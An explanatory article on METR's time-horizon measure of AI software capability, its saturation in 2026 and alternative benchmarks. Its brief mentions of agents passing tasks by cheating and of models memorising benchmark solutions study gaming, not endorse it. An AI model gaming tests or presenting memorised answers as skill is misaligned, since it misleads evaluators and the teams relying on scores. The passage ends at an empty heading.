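# Choosing a metric for AI software capability after METR's time horizon saturates

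## What the time horizon measures and how to tell it is saturated

The time horizon measures how well an AI model does software work, in units of human working time. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025 and later plotted leading models' time horizons against their release dates. The plot became one of the best-known charts of AI progress, largely because the time horizons rose so steadily, at first doubling about every seven months. In 2026 the best models caught up with METR's hardest tasks, and the measure could no longer distinguish between leading models. This makes it harder to choose a model for software work or judge whether a new model is better than the one it would replace.

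A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called the task suite, with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A language model on its own only produces text, so for software tasks the tester runs it inside a scaffold (also called a harness), a program that carries out the model's commands on a computer, feeds back the output and keeps a record of earlier steps. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. A human baseline is the measured time or score of a skilled person on the same task. An estimate is an expert's guess at how long a task would take, and METR has mostly had to use estimates for the longest tasks.

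### From human times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) first measures how long people take to complete the tasks. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and timed their attempts. On most of the longer tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff timed the shortest tasks. The first edition drew on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work.

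A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the length is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), where an ordinary average would give five. METR, in *Time horizon limitations* (2026), estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher. METR also leaves out failed attempts. Treating someone who gave up after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six would raise the length estimates further. These conventions are reasonable, but two time horizons are comparable only if they use the same ones.

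The people whose times were measured were also new to the work. On a small set of fixes to METR's internal code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained that code. So a two-hour task is one that takes a competent newcomer two hours, and it could take someone who knows the project well under half an hour. The time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

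Once the task lengths are set, METR chooses a scaffold using a small, separate set of tasks, then does six independent runs of the model on each task in the main suite, according to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. (The 2025 paper used eight.) Each run has a time limit and a limit on how much text the model may process. A program marks each run as pass or fail. For tasks with a sliding score, such as a trained model's error, METR sets the pass mark at human level. Reviewers then look for runs that passed by cheating, meaning by a method the task did not allow, and correct the marks.

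The last step turns passes and failures into hours. For each model METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the probability that the model completes a task, and t is the task's length in human time. Fitting the curve to a model's results gives h and b for that model. When t equals h, the difference of logarithms is zero, exp(0) is 1 and P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are base 2, so each unit of difference is one doubling of task length. With an illustrative b of 0.6, a model passes 65% of tasks half as long as its horizon, 77% of those a quarter as long, and 35% of those twice as long. METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which only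 changes the scale of b.

The fitted h and b are the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, are grouped into families. Each task from a large family gets less weight in the fit, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not count as twenty separate tests of skill.

An 80% time horizon comes out of the same curve. Setting P to 0.8 and rearranging gives

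b(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

and so the 80% horizon lies 1.386 / b doublings below the 50% horizon. With b at 0.6 that is 2.31 doublings, and 2 to the power 2.31 is almost exactly 5. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 2 hours 25 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a gap of roughly this size in their data. Their best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15.

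The 80% horizon is not independent of the 50% horizon, because both are calculated from the same two fitted numbers. METR points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks, because the extra successes flatten the fitted curve. Measuring a 99% horizon is not feasible. METR estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken.

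A model that passes half the tasks of a given length can pass some of them every time and fail others every time. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025), whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours and always failed another third. Its results varied between runs only on the rest. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found the same pattern throughout. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the model passed every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Running a model six times on one task therefore yields much less information than running it once on six tasks, which is a serious problem when tasks are scarce.

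In the same reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian test the formula's main assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. The assumption fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks are about equally hard for the models. They conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. This mostly affects models of the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, their more flexible curves nearly coincide with the plain logistic one, so this flat range cannot explain why the 2026 readings became less reliable.

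### The tasks in TH1.1

The supply of long tasks explains it better. TH1.1, the suite METR has used since January 2026, has 228 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files probably contains a password. Another 157 come from the HCAST collection and range from looking up a fact to many hours of programming; one eight-hour example is to make a financial testing tool run thirty times faster on a graphics processor. The remaining five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. No task is longer than 30 hours.

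METR increased the number of long tasks (8 hours or more) from 14 to 31 in this version, but it had human baselines for only 5 of the 31. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares estimates with measured times and finds that about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task labelled 16 hours might take 6. The same analysis gives a reason to expect the longest labels to be too long, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

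The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. (These are not the same five as the long tasks with measured human times.) One task changes a model's success rate on this group by 20 percentage points, compared with about 3 points on all 31 long tasks. A model that passes three of the five has a success rate of 60%, but by the usual statistics its true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to about 95%. Running the five tasks again does little to narrow that range, because repeated runs mostly agree with each other.

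If these five tasks alone determined the curve and b were 0.6, a move from 40% to 60% would multiply the time horizon by about two and a half. The other 223 tasks reduce this effect, but only through the curve's assumed shape, because they contain no direct information about how the model performs on a two-day task.

Coverage was already thin before 2026. In *How to game the METR plot*, the blogger shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the older suite, the range where the time horizons of that year's best models fell. The new problem with the 2026 models was that almost no tasks were longer than their time horizons.

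### How the saturation showed

A test is saturated when the best models fail too few of its tasks for their scores to distinguish them. METR conceded in its January announcement of TH1.1 that the new suite had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026), which covers the months to February, described the suite as "now nearly saturated".

The readings show the same thing. The first five rows of the table below come from METR's January figures. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, published by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) at the start of April. The last row comes from The Decoder. The final column is the upper end of the interval divided by the reading.

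| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |
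| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | at most 3.4 |

For years the upper end of METR's 95% interval was about twice the estimated time horizon. For Opus 4.6 it was more than five times the estimate. METR computes the interval by drawing task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, with replacement, refitting the curve to each draw, and reporting the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. A model whose horizon falls in the middle of the suite's range fails many longer tasks and solves many shorter ones, so every draw limits the estimate in both directions. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks and failed only a few long ones. When a draw leaves out those few failures, nothing limits the estimate from above, and the fitted horizon rises sharply. In a post that Lee quotes, David Rein of METR insisted that people should take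 the organisation's warnings about extreme noise literally.

The time horizon of a model in this position is also sensitive to its results on easy tasks. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was strictly better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and without results on longer tasks to pull it down, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line later. A shallower curve also puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, whereas the illustrative slope would give a fifth.

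A mistake in METR's fitting code also distorted readings more at this end of the scale. Until March 2026 the code contained a penalty term that made every curve slightly too flat, and removing it cut the 50% readings of recent models by up to 20%. (The first five rows of the table predate the correction.) Other defensible ways to analyse the data, such as using a differently shaped curve or allowing for noisy task lengths, mostly lower the reading for Opus 4.6 further. The reading generally stays inside the published interval, but this is only weak reassurance because the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours.

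METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and reported only "at least 16 hours", with no point estimate and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval's upper end is lower than that of Opus 4.6, but both upper ends lie far beyond the longest task in the suite and come from extrapolating the curve to task lengths with no data. The narrower interval is therefore not evidence that the measurement has become reliable again. When METR added the model to its web page on 8 May, it attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, accordingly leaves every model above 16 hours out of its trend line.

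METR later gave three readings instead of one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In November it published results on longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### Checking any test for saturation

Nothing in this story is peculiar to METR, and anyone with results for each task can look for the same symptoms in another benchmark.

The first step in checking for saturation is to count the valid tasks that the best models fail, which a percentage score doesn't show. A score of 95% on a benchmark of 200 tasks leaves ten failures, but if six of those tasks have a faulty scorer, only four of the failures are valid. The headroom, meaning the share of valid tasks that the best model still fails, is then 4 in 194, or about 2%. Faulty tasks are common enough to be worth checking for. When METR prepared TH1.1, it removed 15 of its original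 170 tasks and changed 53 others, in many cases because the instructions were confusing, the scorer had errors or the task was easy to cheat. It also helps to separate the tasks that every model fails, which leave room to measure future models, from those that some pass and others fail, which are the only ones that can rank today's models.

Another sign of saturation is a confidence interval that extends beyond the hardest tasks in the test. An upper end of 66 hours is a warning by itself if the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours. On a benchmark that reports percentages, the equivalent sign is an interval that reaches 100%. A score published without an interval could still be saturated, since the tester may not have computed one.

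People often judge whether the order of two models is certain by checking whether their intervals overlap, but this is a poor test. A LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, complains that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the second model, released fifteen months later, is obviously better. This is a fair complaint about the chart, but the order can be more certain than the overlap suggests. All the models face the same tasks, and an unlucky selection of hard ones lowers all their measured time horizons together, so the difference between two models is known more precisely than either model's time horizon. METR makes this point too, but adds that it still makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. METR computes each model's interval separately, so the published intervals cannot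 show how certain the difference is.

The better procedure is to draw tasks at random with replacement until the draw is as large as the suite, score both models on it, record which scores higher, and repeat this a few thousand times. If one model scores higher in 95% of the draws, the ranking is reasonably safe. Where tasks come in families, whole families should be drawn together, because otherwise near-copies of one task would be counted as independent evidence.

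Suppose model A passes every task that model B passes, plus one more. A random draw leaves out that extra task a little more than a third of the time, which makes the models tie. With two extra tasks they tie in about 13% of draws, and with three in just under 5%. So A needs a lead of at least three tasks even when B never beats it on any task, and each task that B passes and A fails raises this minimum. Many announced leads on nearly saturated benchmarks would fail this test.

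The final check is to drop each task in turn and recompute the horizon, then do the same for each group of similar tasks. METR has published something close to this for TH1.1. Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public, and METR recalculated the horizons without them to see whether models might have benefited from having seen them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on four of the five problems. On one of them, the pass rate rose from 0 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR regards the scores as legitimate. The model is good at that kind of optimisation problem, but a horizon that depends so heavily on a handful of tasks can't be used to determine which of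 two closely matched models is ahead.

A saturated time horizon can still serve as a lower bound. The bottom of Mythos Preview's interval, 8.5 hours, is above the top of GPT-5's, 8 hours, so Mythos Preview is clearly ahead of the August 2025 model on these tasks. Its interval overlaps with Opus 4.6's, which runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the published readings don't show which of those two is ahead.

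## Extending the time horizon with longer tasks

To keep measuring models in hours of human work after TH1.1, evaluators must demand a higher success rate on the same tasks, add tasks that take people longer, or predict human times from the models' own results. METR has added longer tasks. The best models still fail some of them, but METR has timed people on hardly any.

### Demanding a higher success rate

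When METR published its reading for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the chart. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, called this a red herring in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He accepted that Mythos Preview had beaten the suite at 50% success, but thought plenty of headroom remained at 80%, and more at 95%. He also considered 50% a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work.

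In his November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam is right about the 80% horizon, which he gives as 4 hours for Mythos Preview, the last model on METR's TH1.1 chart. METR can estimate this value from data because its suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than 4 hours. But the suite had almost no tasks longer than the 50% estimate of "at least 16 hours".

A 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours give the fitted curve a slope of b = 0.69. At this slope, the odds of success equal the 50% horizon divided by the task's length. The odds on a 4-hour task are therefore 16 to 4, or 80%. A 95% chance of success requires odds of 19 to 1, so the task can last at most a nineteenth of 16 hours, or about 51 minutes. The last column below shows how much the horizon would fall if the model failed one more task in a group of twenty, assuming that only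 those twenty tasks determine the curve's position.

| Success rate | Implied horizon of Mythos Preview | Effect of one more failure in 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | −18% |
| 80% | 4 hours | −25% |
| 95% | about 50 minutes | −53% |

(If the true 50% horizon is above 16 hours, the curve is flatter and the 95% horizon is shorter still.)

The 95% horizon still has headroom in theory, but a single task can halve the measured value. Faulty tasks make this worse. If one task in twenty has a broken scorer, a perfect model passes only 95% of the tasks, and its 95% horizon mostly measures the suite's errors. Marcus points out that nobody has data at 95% or 99%.

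Requiring 80% success instead of 50% also does little to separate two models with tied 50% horizons, because it uses the same tasks and results. METR fits a separate slope for each model. Alexander Barry, in work for METR, found that using one slope for all models predicted unseen results better, and Nguyen and Fithian replicated his finding. With a shared slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two horizons must rank the models in the same order. With separate slopes the order can differ, but only because the slopes differ, and the strongest models' slopes depend heavily on a few stray failures on easy tasks. Holding the slope fixed also means that an extra pass can only raise a model's horizon, which avoids the problem of perfect scores on short tasks lowering Opus 4.6's estimated horizon.

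The 80% horizon is still the better number for a team that cares about reliability. For many purposes, comparing success rates at a fixed task length is better still. Nguyen and Fithian plot each model's estimated chance of success on tasks of 1, 4 and 16 hours, among other lengths. A team whose typical job takes a competent newcomer half a day can use the 4-hour figure instead of the horizon.

### Building longer tasks

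Marcus also complained that the suite covers only jobs of a day or two, while a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years. Longer tasks would address this, but timing people on them costs more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that two baselines each for fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars. At the same rate, fifty 200-hour tasks would need 20,000 hours and more than six million dollars, not counting attempts by people who give up. The whole first edition of the time horizon used 2,529 hours. Each 200-hour attempt would occupy one person for five working weeks.

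Adding longer tasks may also help only briefly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that the tasks added in January had significantly narrowed the confidence intervals for recent models, but Opus 4.6, released the next month, had a very wide one.

A model's measured time horizon also changes when the task suite changes. GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 17 minutes on the old suite to 3 hours 34 minutes on TH1.1, an increase of 56%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the different tasks and to random noise between runs. One model's time horizon on one suite therefore can't be compared with another model's on a different suite.

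METR published the next extension, TH2, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues selected tasks relevant to AI research and development to judge how much public models could speed up that work. The longest tasks take an estimated 200 hours, up from 30 in TH1.1. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That would put the leading 50% horizons near 40 hours, but a second-hand figure of "about a week" is too imprecise to rank models.

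Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. At 3.6 months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 10 in a year, but the ends of the interval give factors of about 52 and 5.5. Press accounts put the doubling time on the original chart at four months. This is well inside the new interval, so TH2 provides no good evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down.

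METR's naive extrapolation of the trend puts 50% horizons at 200 hours in July 2027. The best models would then pass half of the longest tasks in the suite, but TH2 would probably stop being useful for ranking them before that. METR called TH1.1 readings unreliable above 16 hours, a little over half the length of that suite's longest task. The same fraction of 200 hours is 107 hours. On these assumptions, TH2 can compare the strongest models until the trend reaches 107 hours in roughly April 2027, five months after its publication. Anyone who plans to use TH2 for a purchase later in 2027 should have another measure ready.

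The models did less well on METR's more expensive tasks, so a tester who drops those tasks to save money will get longer horizons. The weaker results on expensive tasks also fit better with OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that agents inside the company completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

### Tasks without a pass mark

METR also gave the models work that requires judgment and offers no quick feedback. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

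METR rated Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR's staff would not have used any of the designs, so the bar must be lower than what would be useful in practice.

METR cannot use these results to calculate the time horizon. Fitting the logistic curve requires a pass or a failure for each run and a human time for each task, and a verdict of "borderline above the bar" provides neither. METR could set a pass mark, but it has few such tasks. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the post, told MIT Technology Review that work of this kind is by nature "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". He expects trends on it to remain hard to establish.

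The omission probably makes the models look more capable than they are. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer. A time horizon that relies on automatic scoring tests the same kind of work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed METR's more creative tasks and said he was not surprised that the models fell short on them. For a team choosing a coding model, a 40-hour horizon is evidence of how the model handles well-specified jobs with a checkable result, but it is very little evidence of whether the model can decide which job is worth doing.

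### Lengths that nobody has timed

Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, and one of METR's authors says formal baselines exist for only three of the tasks. In METR's earlier comparison, about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length. If the new estimates are no more accurate, a task labeled 200 hours could take 50 hours or 800.

Three measured tasks could show only roughly whether the estimates are too long or too short overall. Averaging three independent errors shrinks their spread by the square root of 3, which on a logarithmic scale reduces a factor of 4 to 4 to the power 1/√3, or about 2.2. So even if METR rescaled every label to agree with the three measured tasks, a horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 18 to 90 hours. This assumes that the three are typical of the rest, which is doubtful because people are more likely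 to finish shorter and clearer tasks.

If every label of human completion time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long, but the order of the models and the doubling time don't change. An error that grows with task length also distorts the doubling time. For example, if each doubling of the label corresponds to only 0.8 of a doubling in true human time, a horizon that appears to double every 3.6 months actually doubles every 4.5 months. METR warns that the longest labels in TH1.1 are probably too long, which suggests an error of this kind.

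ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results with uncertain human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable:

- including the uncertainty in the human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%;
- a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction;
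- taking account of failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%.

Stronger engineers may have taken on the harder tasks. If so, the lengths assigned to those tasks are too short compared with those of the easy tasks, and the measured doubling time is too long. This remains untested because METR has not released the necessary data.

Even the tasks that people completed have drawn criticism. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the original suite relied on 286 successful attempts at 97 of its longer tasks, about three per task, by engineers whom METR found mostly through its staff's professional contacts. He calls it "unscientific in the extreme" to generalise from so few people to software engineers at large. He also objects to METR's hourly pay of $50 to $100, which meant that slower workers earned more.

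The objection to the sample is sound if the horizon is meant to represent the working time of an average engineer. The objection to the pay is weaker than it looks because, as Witkin describes, there were also bonuses. One, for completing the task, was half the hourly rate times the average time people spent on it. Another, for beating everyone else's time, was the full hourly rate times that average. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone paid $80 an hour would earn $80 by dawdling for an extra hour but risk losing a $320 speed bonus. Only people with little hope of being fastest gain by going slowly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also notes that attempts longer than eight hours counted as failures. On tasks near this limit, only the quick finishers' times entered the average, which biases it in the opposite direction, toward shorter times.

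Witkin's case against the tasks is stronger. METR had already listed five ways they differ from real work. A program scores them, they involve no other agents, resources are rarely limited, a single mistake is rarely disastrous, and the environment changes little unless the agent changes it. METR also rated the tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors, and no model passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. But METR tested the models of early 2025, the best of which had a time horizon of about an hour, so the result doesn't show what current models can do.

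He also worries about contamination, where models may have seen the answers in training. Of the 35 task families he could identify in the original suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. When METR recalculated TH1.1 without its public tasks, most horizons changed little, which partly addresses this concern. The main exception was Opus 4.6's horizon.

METR has acknowledged the lack of realism from the start, and November's open-ended tasks partly address it. Fox reports in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the original paper's authors has responded to criticism of the method and maintains that the central findings hold. Most of these disputes matter less than Witkin suggests for comparing two current models, because slow or unrepresentative engineers distort both models' horizons in the same way. Contamination can still skew the comparison,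 since one developer may have trained on a public task when its rival did not.

### Predicting human times from model results

If timing people is too expensive, perhaps models' results can be used to estimate how long tasks take people. A task that only the strongest models solve probably takes a person a long time. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea. It starts with a grid of models and tasks, and counts a model as passing one of METR's tasks if it succeeded in at least half of its runs. The tasks are METR's original 170 plus four other sets: SWE-bench Verified (fixes to real software projects), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (professional work from 44 occupations) and Cybench (security puzzles). The grid is about half full, because nobody has run every model on every task.

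To this grid they fit an item-response model, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tasks together:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

θ is the AI model's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance of succeeding. The formula depends only on the gap between θ and d, so they have no natural unit. BRIDGE supplies one by fitting a straight line between d and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26. The same line converts the difficulty of any other task into hours, and a model's ability into a time horizon.

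On METR's tasks, the line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. A line can fit this well and still miss individual tasks by a lot because the tasks range so widely, from about a second to 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. If task lengths had a standard deviation of four doublings, the typical error would be 1.7 doublings, or more than a factor of three.

Cybench is a harder test because BRIDGE did not use the benchmark's human times for calibration. The predictions explained 45% of the variation in those times, and 92.3% of the predictions fell between half and twice the recorded time. Annotators had sorted the SWE-bench Verified tasks into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours, and the predicted times rose from each band to the next.

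Liu and colleagues also asked two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to estimate the human times from the task descriptions. Both consistently overestimated the Cybench times, and their estimates for SWE-bench Verified were too close together to distinguish the longer time bands. These errors are a reason for caution about using model estimates to fill in missing human baselines.

BRIDGE is cheap because it needs only model runs, many of which already exist. It also works well when some results are missing. When Liu and colleagues deleted half of the results at random, the ranking of tasks by difficulty hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original).

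But this method fails on tasks that no model has solved, which are the ones a saturated suite needs. The results show that such a task is hard but not how hard, so the team left these tasks out of the Cybench analysis. The method could give a usable prediction for a 200-hour task only after some model had solved it. Even then, converting the result into hours would mean extrapolating from a line fitted to tasks of at most 30 hours.

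The resulting horizons also differ from METR's. BRIDGE puts the best model in its data at roughly two hours. That data includes Claude Opus 4.5, which METR's January table lists at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a lower bound of 2 hours 50 minutes. The additional benchmarks and different scaffolds may explain the gap, but the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Liu and colleagues' finding that horizons double about every six months is only partly independent support for METR's trend, though they present it as independent. The hours come from METR's own timings, and the paper's argument for a straight line assumes that human task lengths and model ability both follow METR's kind of steady growth.

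### Whether human time keeps tracking difficulty

METR's curve and BRIDGE both assume that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian checked this on TH1.1 by estimating each task's difficulty from all 26 models' results and plotting it against human time. They compared the plot with a reference line that has the slope expected if human time accounted for half of the variation in difficulty. By this standard, human time predicts difficulty well over the suite as a whole, but not between 2 and 30 minutes, where the plot is flat.

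The strong link between how long a task takes humans and how often AI succeeds at it is specific to software. As Nguyen and Fithian recount, METR found only a weak link on video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues later found the same on a broad range of economically relevant work.

Nguyen and Fithian then built two alternatives to the straight line. Model 1 keeps a shared slope but replaces the logarithm of human time with a curve, the same for every AI model, that may bend but never turns downwards. Model 2 also lets each task be harder or easier than its length suggests, lets tasks from one family resemble each other, and accounts for repeated runs tending to agree. To test the alternatives, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results on the fifth. Both beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, but the gains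 were modest, and for most individual AI models they were too small to distinguish from chance.

The gains come mainly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The estimated horizon changed substantially for six of these models, in some cases moving outside METR's 95% interval.

Model 2 gives each AI model an ability score, estimated partly from the human times, before converting anything into hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Model 2's own time horizons do. METR's chart therefore seems to measure ability well even where its conversion into hours is inaccurate. Someone who only wants to know which of two models is better can use the ability score without converting it into hours.

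The conversion matters again once tasks last longer than a day. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue beyond 30 hours. Perhaps a five-week project is mostly a string of one-day jobs that the model can already do, in which case a small improvement could raise its horizon from 40 hours to 200. Or perhaps long projects fail because early mistakes accumulate, and a large improvement would barely lengthen the horizon. METR's logistic fit would look much the same either way, since it assumes the straight line. A plot of difficulty against human time would show any bend, but it needs reliable human times for the long tasks, and METR has formal baselines for only three of them.

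## Picking a software benchmark that still separates models

Human times are scarce for tasks that take a week or more, but a comparison of two models doesn't need them. A tester can run both models on an ordinary software benchmark and count how many tasks each one completes. In 2026, however, two of the best-known benchmarks stopped distinguishing the leading models, and their scores alone did not reveal why. Five checks, starting with the quickest, catch most of the problems:

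1. The best model still fails a good share of the tasks.
2. Those failures are real: the task descriptions are complete, and the scorers accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones.
3. The models did not see the solutions in training (contamination) and cannot look them up during the test.
4. There are enough tasks for the gap between two models to exceed the sampling error.
5. The tasks resemble the work that the model will do.

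The second and third checks usually depend on an audit of the benchmark. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes the audit's results, any requirements that the tests assume but the description omits, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now publishes reviews of benchmark quality, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

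### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI developers widely quoted their scores on it when they launched new models. Each of its 500 tasks is based on an issue that programmers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue report and the code from before the fix. Its solution passes if the tests that came with the original fix now succeed and the project's older tests still do.

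In February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months, with about 95 tasks still failed. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

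In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require one particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. For example, one task describes a single error in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a fix for three.

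Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Only about 13 of the best model's 95 failures would then be on valid tasks, so it could improve on only about 3% of the 418 valid tasks.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that the organization had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%. Such a rate does little harm while a benchmark is new, but faulty tasks make up a growing share of failures as models improve. For a model that scores 40%, 82 faulty tasks would be about a quarter of its 300 failures. For a model that scores 80%, they could be most of its 100 failures.

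Scores then rose past the supposed ceiling. Vals AI, an independent tester, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard as of 1 September 2026, so the model failed 15 tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. A strong model can infer some unstated requirements from the surrounding code, but it may also have memorized the answer.

OpenAI had found evidence of memorization in February. It had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach as it went. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, and a second model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the changed line of code and its line number when given little more than a task's identifier. The experiment proves that the models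 had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

SWE-bench Verified also does badly on the last two checks. It has many tasks, but the first and third models on Vals AI's leaderboard are only four tasks apart. The tasks are also narrow, since they all come from Python projects and most need little code. METR (2026) found that the reference fixes in its sample changed about 17 lines on average. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February, Vals AI no longer runs it on new models, and Epoch AI labels it "Flawed".

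### What 80.3% means on SWE-bench Pro

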